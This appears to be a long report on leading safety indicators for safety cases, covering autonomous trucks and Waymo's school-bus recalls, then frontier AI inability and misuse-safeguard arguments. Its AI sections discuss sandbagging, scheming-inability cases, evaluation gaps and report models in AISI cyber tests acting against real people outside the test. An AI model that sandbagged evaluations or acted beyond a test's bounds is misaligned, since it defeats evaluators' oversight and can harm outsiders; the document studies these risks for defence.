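| What the meta-SPI detects | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator was violated | The set gives too little early warning |
| An indicator on a higher-level claim is violated, but none below it | The branch needs more or better low-level indicators |
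| Nobody can find the cause of a violation | The system records too little for a diagnosis |
| Low-level violations continue, and neither their correlations nor other data explain them | The team does not understand what has changed |
| Violations of the same indicator continue after a response | The response did not work |
| Higher-level violations still come as a surprise after the team has revised the lower-level indicators | The revision did not improve prediction |
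| Violations continue after the operator has restricted operation | The restriction is too weak |

The second row is particularly useful because it can reveal a gap without an accident. For example, trucks might repeatedly drive on in heavy snowfall, violating an indicator on the claim that they handle such conditions safely. If every indicator for snow recognition and for the manoeuvre stayed within its threshold, the team knows to search that branch of the argument for a gap.

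The first row needs refinement. Most safety cases allow a small number of losses, and one of these can happen while every protection performs as assumed. The lower-level indicators should then show no violations. A single loss without a warning is a reason to investigate, but only a loss rate above what the safety case allows, with no lower-level violations, shows that the set of indicators is inadequate.

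A poor set of indicators can also look good by chance. With 30 independent lower-level indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, at least one will be violated in about 79% of months, so most losses would seem to have had a warning. The meta-SPI should count only violations in the branch that explains the loss. If that branch has three indicators, the chance of a coincidental warning falls to about 14%.

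These monitors are not yet SPIs by Koopman and Kane's definition, because they detect events but have no numerical thresholds. A team could set a threshold, for example by requiring a relevant warning before at least 9 in 10 violations of higher-level indicators.

Ratiu and colleagues had not validated the set in 2024, and there appears to be no published test of it yet. Herd and Heinemann describe the meta-SPIs and suggest engineers could adapt them to arguments with numerical confidence, but their experiment uses one ordinary indicator on one claim.

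### Auditing the pedestrian-detection example

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy published their pedestrian-detection argument both with and without challenges, which makes it a convenient fragment for trying a coverage audit. In the version with challenges, four of the ten claims have no identified operational challenge, so no monitor traces directly to them.

| Claim without a challenge | Could field data contradict it? | Nearest existing monitor |
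|---|---|---|
| The component passed the relevant tests | Not for the tested version, but an update needs new tests | Software version |
| The machine-learning model meets its own safety requirements | Yes, for example if the scenes it meets change | Missed pedestrians, and unusual camera images |
| The design decisions were appropriate | Yes, if experience shows that a decision was wrong | Incident reports |
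| The development process kept out hazardous errors | Yes, if such an error turns up in service | Software bug reports |

The test results, an item of evidence, have no indicator either. This gap matters less because the results are a historical record, and separate challenges already address whether the tests represent real operation.

The most serious gap is in the claim about the model's requirements. The operator counts pedestrians missed by the whole detection component, so a rise in the count might come from the model or from a dirty camera. If the requirements also limit false detections, the count doesn't cover that part of the claim. The gap in the claim about the development process is easier to close, because engineers already collect bug reports and only need to link them to this claim as well.

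The audit can also trace monitors back to challenges. Four of the nine monitors in the published table have no challenge in this fragment: incident reports, camera calibration, camera drift and lidar availability. These presumably belong to claims in related parts of the safety case.

For the same reason, the four blank claims are not proof of a flaw in the full argument. The fragment is a simplified extract that omits further argument and evidence beneath three of them. An auditor of a real vehicle would need the complete safety case before calling any of the four a coverage gap.

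### What to monitor first

No team can monitor everything. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept that some triggers may have a higher priority than others, but they do not say how to rank them. A reasonable rule is to ask, for each claim that could fail in service, how much harm its failure could cause, how much margin there is before it fails, how likely it is to change, and whether another indicator would reveal the failure in time.

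The table applies the rule to the trucks, using claims adapted from Loba and colleagues and invented answers.

| Claim | Harm if it fails | Margin | Likely to change? | Would another indicator reveal it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks recognise heavy snowfall | Severe | Small | Yes, every winter | No | Monitor first |
| Recognising forbidden conditions leads to a completed manoeuvre | Severe | Moderate | At software updates | Partly, through records of trucks that drove on | Monitor second |
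| Trucks recognise the type of road | Severe | Large | Rarely | Yes, the route log | Rely on the route log |
| The software compares conditions with the permitted limits correctly | Severe | None, because any error falsifies it | Only at updates | No | Test at every update |

The last row shows why a high priority does not always require a field metric. If the comparison can change only when engineers install new software, testing before each installation protects the claim better than months of driving data.

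It's safer to start with the claims whose failure would cause the worst harm and use the other answers to rank them. Engineers should not add the four answers into a score, because a claim whose failure would kill people could then rank below several that are merely likely to drift.

For the fourth question, another indicator counts as a substitute only if it warns early enough and does not depend on the same data. Laxman and colleagues note that indicators on sufficiently detailed subclaims can reveal a violation before a safety-critical event. A small set should therefore include at least one indicator on the top claim, to catch what everyone overlooked, and the rest should cover the highest-ranked subclaims.

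If the team decides not to monitor a claim, it should record the claim as an accepted doubt and give the reason. It can then revisit the decision at the periodic reviews that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend, for instance when new technology makes a measurement possible.

### Why a percentage misleads

A team can raise a summary figure such as "90% of claims have an indicator" without making anyone safer, by splitting a well-monitored claim into five and attaching the same data to each, or by adding indicators to trivial claims. The figure also gives a claim about emergency braking the same weight as one about the date format in a maintenance record.

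Coverage can be complete even when the argument lacks a necessary claim, as the truck example shows. In the original template that Loba and colleagues use, two claims supported the safe response to forbidden conditions: the truck determines the conditions correctly, and it recognises when they are outside the limits. Indicators on both would have given 100% coverage. But a truck could satisfy both claims, recognise the snowfall and keep driving, because no claim said that recognition leads to a manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add that claim and treat its absence as a sign that the template needs improvement. With indicators on only the original two claims, coverage then falls to two out of three, although the argument has improved.

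They suggest the success rate of minimal risk manoeuvres as the indicator for the new claim, which would bring coverage back to 100%. But they calculate this rate only from manoeuvres that the system has triggered. If a truck recognises snowfall and never starts the manoeuvre, the failure is not counted, even though the new claim rules it out. Dividing successful manoeuvres by all recognised exits from the permitted conditions would count such failures.

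Both versions of the metric count as full coverage in a percentage, so assessors have to look at each claim as well as the total. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026) evaluate the support for claims individually and in aggregate, and call even this "not conclusive on its own".

A more useful summary lists the unmonitored claims in order of priority and states how large a deterioration each indicator can detect and how quickly. Suppose the trucks missed 1% of heavy snowfall encounters in testing. If that rate rises to 4%, the indicator in the register has about a 99% chance of being violated once all 500 encounters come from the worse system. In winter, 50 trucks each running 20 hours a day need about 100 days to collect that many. The claim counts as covered, but a fault that appears in December might not cause a violation until most of the winter is over.

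## What must happen when an indicator is violated?

Under UL 4600, a metric that violates its threshold counts as evidence that the attached claim is false. Somebody then has to find out whether the claim is false, what else depends on it, and whether the system can keep operating in the meantime. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call this an impact assessment. It leads either to action or to a written rebuttal explaining why the argument still holds.

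### From alarm to diagnosis

The engineers first check that the logged events happened, that the log counts each one once, and that the exposure and software version are right. For missed pedestrians, this may mean watching the recordings behind the count. If the claim is about protecting people from serious harm, the operator can restrict the system before checking the data and lift the restriction if the alarm proves false.

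Next, engineers look for every part of the argument that the violation affects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect them to review at least every branch that refers to the trigger. If a camera drifts faster than its designers assumed, for example, the drift could affect every subsystem that uses the camera, and the claims about those subsystems may be in different branches. So engineers need to be able to search the argument by component as well as by indicator.

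One violation can have several explanations. The first column of the table lists the ones Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest for a rate of missed pedestrians that exceeds the test rate by more than 10%. The other columns add a possible check and response for each.

| What the violation may mean | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test or design evidence was poor | Rerun the original tests and add the scenes with missed pedestrians | Stop relying on the old results and test again |
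| Operating conditions differ from those the engineers expected | Compare images from the misses with the test images | Keep vehicles out of the new conditions until engineers have tested them |
| A subsystem performs worse than expected | Break down the misses by sensor, vehicle and software version | Repair or update it, and correct the assumed failure rate |
| Engineers set the trigger badly | Calculate how often a vehicle that performs as tested would cross it | Correct the trigger |

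The engineers also have to establish how far the problem extends. It may undermine claims higher in the argument, and it may affect the whole fleet or only the vehicles in one region.

A badly set trigger is the most convenient explanation, because nobody has to change the vehicle. Whether it is plausible depends on how the team set the trigger. An unchanged vehicle would often set off the 10% trigger over 1,000 miles but almost never over 100,000, so a false alarm is a reasonable explanation only over the shorter distance.

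### Rebuttals that explain everything away

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give examples of rebuttals. The operator might argue that there have been no significant incidents, that other sensors make up for the shortfall, or that the violation happened in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. They want the team to document each rebuttal and suggest adding it to the argument to show how the team resolved the challenge.

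A written rebuttal is a claim that can turn out false. If the lidar is compensating for a weak camera, the safety case now relies more on the lidar, which may need a stricter threshold. If the conditions were unusual, the operator can count how often they recur. The absence of incidents is the weakest argument, because a leading indicator is meant to warn before incidents occur.

A determined team could still find a rebuttal for every violation. One safeguard is to compare the number of violations the team attributes to chance with the number expected by chance. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, the team should expect one false alarm a month on average. Four or more would occur in only about 1.6% of months, so a team that dismissed four violations in one month as chance should re-examine them.

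### When may a team change the threshold?

A team can also end a violation by raising the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold was 11 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, and the requirement allowed 20. If the team raises the threshold by 10% after each violation, each increase looks small, as in practical drift. But the seventh takes it to about 21.4, and the fleet can then fail the requirement without violating the indicator.

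But some thresholds are wrong, and people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. The following conditions for a legitimate change are a proposal and do not come from a standard:

- The team identifies which input to the original derivation was wrong or has changed, and gives evidence for the new value. The fact that the metric keeps crossing the threshold is not enough.
- The claims higher in the argument still hold at the new threshold. The team checks this with all the other thresholds at their limits, so that two indicators don't use up the same margin.
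- The new threshold still detects a dangerous deterioration early enough for the operator to respond.
- The team tests the new threshold on data other than those that caused the violation.
- Someone who is not responsible for keeping the service running approves the change, and the operator keeps reporting the metric against the old threshold for a while.

The team could keep the trigger at 11 but compare the rates over 100,000 miles instead of 1,000. This could meet the conditions, because it removes most false alarms without allowing the vehicle to miss more pedestrians. The team would have to show that waiting for the extra miles is acceptable. Raising the trigger to 13 because the fleet now misses 12 would fail the first condition.

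The team might instead relax the requirement from 20 misses to 25. That changes a claim in the safety case, so whoever accepted the original case should decide whether to accept the new one.

### Responses and how long they take

If the team has no good rebuttal, it has to act. Ratiu and colleagues divide the responses into three groups. Engineers can revise the safety case and its indicators, for example by adding an indicator for a newly discovered hazard. They can change how the fleet operates by shortening maintenance intervals, lowering speeds, keeping vehicles out of certain areas or, in extreme cases, grounding the whole fleet. Or they can update the system, including its software and training data.

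These responses often go together. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy describe an operator that restricts use while it investigates and repairs a fault. During that period, monitoring continues, and the safety case needs an interim version that states the restriction at the top level. Engineers update the case again once they resolve the problem.

According to Ratiu and colleagues, the time available to respond depends on fleet size and on how much the risk has increased. Suppose a fault causes one extra injury per 10 million miles. In a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, that is one extra injury every five weeks on average. In a fleet ten times as large, it is one every three and a half days. A response time that was acceptable for a pilot project may therefore be too slow after the service expands.

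The safety case therefore needs a claim about response time, such as "The operator can withdraw all vehicles from an area within one hour". Drills and records of past responses can support it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Some developers' frameworks for safety cases include SPIs. Ratiu and colleagues cite the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, by Wagner and Carlan, as one that builds on UL 4600 and makes SPIs central to checking that a safety case is still valid. Regulators' files can show what a developer did in practice. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is a well-documented case.

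Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

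The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report of one such incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's system drove about two million miles a week. The table gives the main dates from Waymo's and NHTSA's documents.

| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
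|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release an urgent software fix | 38 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall | 71 |

Waymo's recall report does not mention a safety-case claim, indicator or threshold, so any link to a safety case is a reconstruction. The field data contradicted a claim such as "A car that stops for a school bus stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals". That claim would have rested on the assumption that the rule about not holding up buses never overrides the rule about stopping for them. Waymo states that the feature was already in the software but caused this behaviour only after the August release. The doubt about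 this assumption was therefore dormant until an update to a different function made it true.

Waymo tracked the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, which is close to an indicator for this claim. Its engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in that rate. The fix took eight weeks from the first known event to reach every car, though some cars received it earlier, from 5 November. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

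**Violations after the fix.** The school district in Austin, Texas, had a separate source of data in its buses' own cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that staff reviewed the video because of the Atlanta incident and found violations, none of which bus drivers had reported to the district.

Austin ISD counted 19 violations by 20 November in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025). Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software updates. The total in Austin reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Cars still waiting for the fix could have caused the first five violations after Waymo's letter, but not the later ones.

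Waymo's recall report attributes only 12 citations to the August release, so some violations may have had other causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

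A different claim failed here, namely that remote assistants recognise active signals. The November fix may have worked as intended. If it did, an indicator for the repaired fault alone would have shown success, but one for the broader claim that cars do not pass stopped school buses would still have been violated. Engineers should check the broader claim before they close a violation.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief said the company disagreed with its risk assessment, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

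In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that there had been no collisions and that the cars performed better around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The absence of collisions proves little, because even if one in ten such violations led to a collision, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no collisions in 24 violations.

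The comparison with human drivers is relevant to overall risk, but not to the claim that the cars obey the rule, since they could pass stopped buses less often than people do and still break it. The comparison also needs a measure of exposure. Peña said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced the number. Over a school year of 36 weeks, 10,000 violations would be about 280 a week, against an average of 1.5 for Waymo in the district's letter. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have a lower violation rate than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that meets stopped school buses.

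In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing exposure data, namely how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the metrics and criteria that Waymo used to assess safety, and for the procedures that could lead Waymo to restrict or ground the fleet.

Waymo acted faster in 2026. When one of its cars drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April, the company restricted operation the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

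A restriction can end too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, after which the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and addressed the root causes. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, after 37 days.

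These cases suggest that Waymo could have restricted operation around school buses long before the software fix was ready. This would have reduced service more than avoiding flooded roads, since the hours the district requested total more than eight a day. But it would have protected children from both the software fault and the remote assistants' mistakes.

NHTSA reopened the question on 9 November 2026 and is now examining whether the recall fixed the defect, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the value of this record as evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Waymo took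 56 days to correct the software fault, but the broader claim was still false after 112 days, when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

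## What can show that a model still lacks a dangerous capability?

In an inability argument, a developer argues that a language model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. The developer has much less to count than Waymo, which could count the school buses its cars passed, because an ability that nobody has used leaves no trace.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a model will not do something, and because developers at the time largely relied on it. The template is a proof of concept that a developer would fill in with its own tests.

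### From the risk to the test results

The main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which nobody has seen yet. A developer can test in advance only for conventional attacks.

Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, an AI model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" would. The non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.

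The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning is that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is plausible but not certain, since a model might be useless to a novice who cannot judge its output and still save an expert weeks of work.

The developer cannot test a model on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer also needs a danger level, the score at which the model would raise a non-expert to an apprentice's standard. Ideally, the developer bases this score on experiments that measure how well people at each skill level do without the model.

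The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. The model can work alone with automatic scoring, work with a person who gives it hints, or advise people who attempt the tasks themselves. If the score stays below the danger level in every setting, and the testing was thorough, the developer concludes that the risk model is not a concern.

For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template gives evidence but no argument for its claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. They are right, since the existence of a monitoring programme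 does not show that the claim is true. They also criticise this kind of safety case for focusing on the moment of deployment instead of the system's whole life.

### What the argument assumes

The proxy tasks have to represent the harm. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, and that scoring tasks separately may not show what the model can do when it combines skills.

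*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in another inability case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company had tested the model for stealth and for situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

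The reviewers also challenged the risk model, which assumes that severe harm requires the stealth of a top human expert. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. If a model could cause severe harm without stealth, a low stealth score would not show that it lacks the ability to cause such harm.

In biology, the doubtful assumption is often about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Their cases include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

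Testers must also bring out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in one attempt in five would fail 12 attempts in a row about 7% of the time, but an attacker who made ten attempts with it would have about an 89% chance of at least one success.

Making a test safer can weaken elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the models used that access to act against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. The controls were necessary, but a model with less access than an attacker would give it may look less capable than it is.

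A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main check is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples of successful solutions. It would be hard for a model to keep hiding an ability through this training.

The argument also assumes that users cannot get much more out of the model than the testers did. Web browsers, fine-tuning and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model plan and act in steps) can all raise a model's score dramatically. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to watch public leaderboards and technical forums for better methods. But some attackers will keep their methods secret, and a state may have private data on vulnerabilities that it can use to train a model. The proposed remedy is to set the danger level conservatively, which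 gives the argument a margin.

The table gives a candidate indicator for each assumption. Goemans and colleagues recommend some of this monitoring but specify no metrics with thresholds, so every threshold here is a new, untested proposal.

| Assumption | Metric | Threshold | Data source | Published or new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks represent the harm | Realistic exercises completed by a model that scored below the danger level | 1 | Simulated attacks run by outside evaluators | New |
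| Testers brought out the full ability | Best outside score on the original tasks, minus the developer's score at release | A quarter of the margin | Outside evaluators using the methods available at release | New, although independent review is a published recommendation |
| New tools add little | Gain from newly published tools on the original tasks | Derived below | Monthly runs with the leading tools | Watching for tools is published, but the metric is new |
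| Fine-tuning adds little | Gain of the best fine-tuned version on the original tasks | Shares the limit for tools | Public versions of open models, or a sample of customers' versions | New |
| The model did not sandbag | Success rate in use minus success rate in tests, for the same type of task | 10 points | Sampled user sessions | New |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Confirmed attacks that used the model and a method outside the risk models | 1 | Misuse investigations and shared threat intelligence | Monitoring is published, but the metric is new |

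The rows on tools and fine-tuning share a limit because a user can combine new tools with fine-tuning, so the developer should test both the original and the fine-tuned model with the new tools.

The metric for sandbagging is the least reliable of the six. Users may succeed more often than testers because they choose easier problems, so a violation would justify repeating the tests but would not prove deception.

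### A trigger for outside tools

In an invented example, a model solves 40% of the proxy tasks with the best tools available at its release. The danger level is 60%, so the margin is 20 points. Newly published tools add 4 points a quarter to the model's score, and a full retest takes two months.

During the two months of the retest, tools will add another 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 points. To finish before the 20-point margin runs out, the developer has to start the retest when the gain reaches 20 − 2.7 = 17.3 points. At this pace, that happens 13 months after release, and the margin runs out at 15 months.

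A real developer needs a lower trigger to allow for delay and error in its measurements. If it measures the gain once a month, the latest figure may be a month old. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score near 55% is about 5 percentage points.

| Step | Allowance in points | Trigger in points of gain | Months until the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month retest | 2.7 | 17.3 | 13 |
| Measurement up to a month old | 1.3 | 16.0 | 12 |
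| One standard error | 5.0 | 11.0 | About 8 |

The uncertainty in the score takes up more time than the retest does. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the trigger could rise to 13.5, which the tools would take about ten months to reach.

Tools also improve in jumps. One release might add 8 points and be followed by a quarter with no progress, which gives the same average. A developer with a trigger of 16 could see a gain of 15 one month and 23 the next. To guard against an 8-point jump, the trigger can be no higher than 12, even before any allowance for error. Temporary protections during the retest would allow a higher trigger.

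The trigger is only a warning level. The claim that the model lacks the capability fails when the gain reaches 20 points.

DeepMind has published a related rule. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the company sets alert thresholds below the level of concern. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the level of concern. Unlike the example above, which covers new tools for an old model, this rule uses the margin to cover new models developed between tests.

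The reviewers point out that developers are deliberately building some of the abilities that models lack according to these arguments, because abilities such as situational awareness make a product more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal from June 2026, recommends several warning levels below a capability threshold, with partial evidence being enough to trigger them. Setting these levels in advance leaves less room for motivated reasoning about the results.

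### Why silence is weak evidence

Most of the indicators in the table come from deliberate tests. Usage logs would be easier to collect, but they record only what users did with a model, which may be less than it can do. A year without a known case of serious misuse may mean that the model lacks the capability, that nobody skilled enough tried to use it, or that somebody did and hid the misuse.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody uses the capability and the developer notices. A quarter in which the developer notices no such use should lower its estimate only from 20% to about 18%. After four such quarters, the estimate would still be about 14%.

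A lack of recorded misuse doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a misuse report in 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* notes that only one case in the report involved the company's newest Fable and Mythos models, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Yet Anthropic considers these models more capable than its older ones. The low count could reflect the shorter time they had to attract misuse and their stronger restrictions on biological questions.

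A developer can learn much more from a positive finding. The same report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said these cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon. An inability argument does not depend on the user's intentions, so even a harmless project can contradict it if the model completes a step it was supposed to be unable to do.

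The scientists had disguised the purpose of their work, so a search for openly malicious requests would have missed them. Developers would do better to sample difficult technical work in the relevant field, whatever reason the user gives for it.

### Where these arguments stand in late 2026

In 2024, AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to support a safety argument. This reasoning no longer works for the most capable models when the risk is cyberattacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of its own cyber capability scale.

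The newest result, from 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

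Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Goemans and colleagues allow their technical non-expert, one of the weakest attackers in the template, $1,000 and several weeks, so both models finished well within that attacker's resources.

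The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

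These caveats matter to a company estimating how likely a break-in is. They do little to support an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model cannot do the harm, and doubt about whether it can is not enough. Some test conditions also held the models back. AISI ran the tests without internet access and considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

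AISI spent five months building the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Once a model completes every task, testers can no longer measure the limit of its ability. A developer could still make a narrow inability argument for GPT-5.6 Sol on hardened networks, but the developer would have to watch closely for new tools. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools during the test, and if somebody published such tools, an older model might be able to use them.

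Inability arguments have lasted longer for biological and chemical weapons, but only at the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 met the lower threshold (CB-1) because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not meet the higher threshold (CB-2), which would require it to functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It took the same position on CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month.

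*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the CB-2 judgment depends mainly on manual tests. Expert testers may notice things an automatic score would miss. But a developer cannot easily repeat their work every month with each new tool, so the trigger in the example above would be hard to use for this claim.

The CB-2 threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new weapons threshold covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways the model might help. A finding of "not reached" may therefore mean something different before and after the change, so anyone comparing models should test them all against the same definition.

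Anthropic also makes an inability argument about automated AI research. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in this respect and not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves time, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support that risk level.

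Some safety-case specialists now doubt that inability should carry any weight in a safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's scheming argument for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They found that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone, and saw a strong case for dropping the inability branch. One challenge they raised was that the model's capability could grow during the period the claim was meant to cover. Without that branch, the company would have to rely on its oversight of the agent's code, and show that it could detect a problem and withdraw the code in time.

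## What can show that misuse safeguards still work?

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument can instead make a safeguard argument, claiming that its protections stop or deter misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. AISI took part in this work, which, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, aimed to find metrics for safeguards and thresholds that correspond to a given level of risk.

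The case concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. X stands for a class of risks and Y for one path to harm within it. The table shortens the claims but keeps the paper's numbering, which has no C2.2.1.1.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not increase risk in class X above a threshold |
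| C1 | The only way it could do so is by helping novices along path Y |
| C2 | Risk through path Y stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within one month of identifying a rising risk |
| C2.2 | Safeguard tests give an upper bound on the risk one month ahead |
| C2.2.1 | The main test does not overestimate the safeguards |
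| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests represent what real users would ask |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones |
| C2.2.1.4 | Red-team members are on average more competent than individual novices |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves the same way in tests and in use |
| C2.2.2 | The developer does not overestimate how much time account bans cost an attacker |
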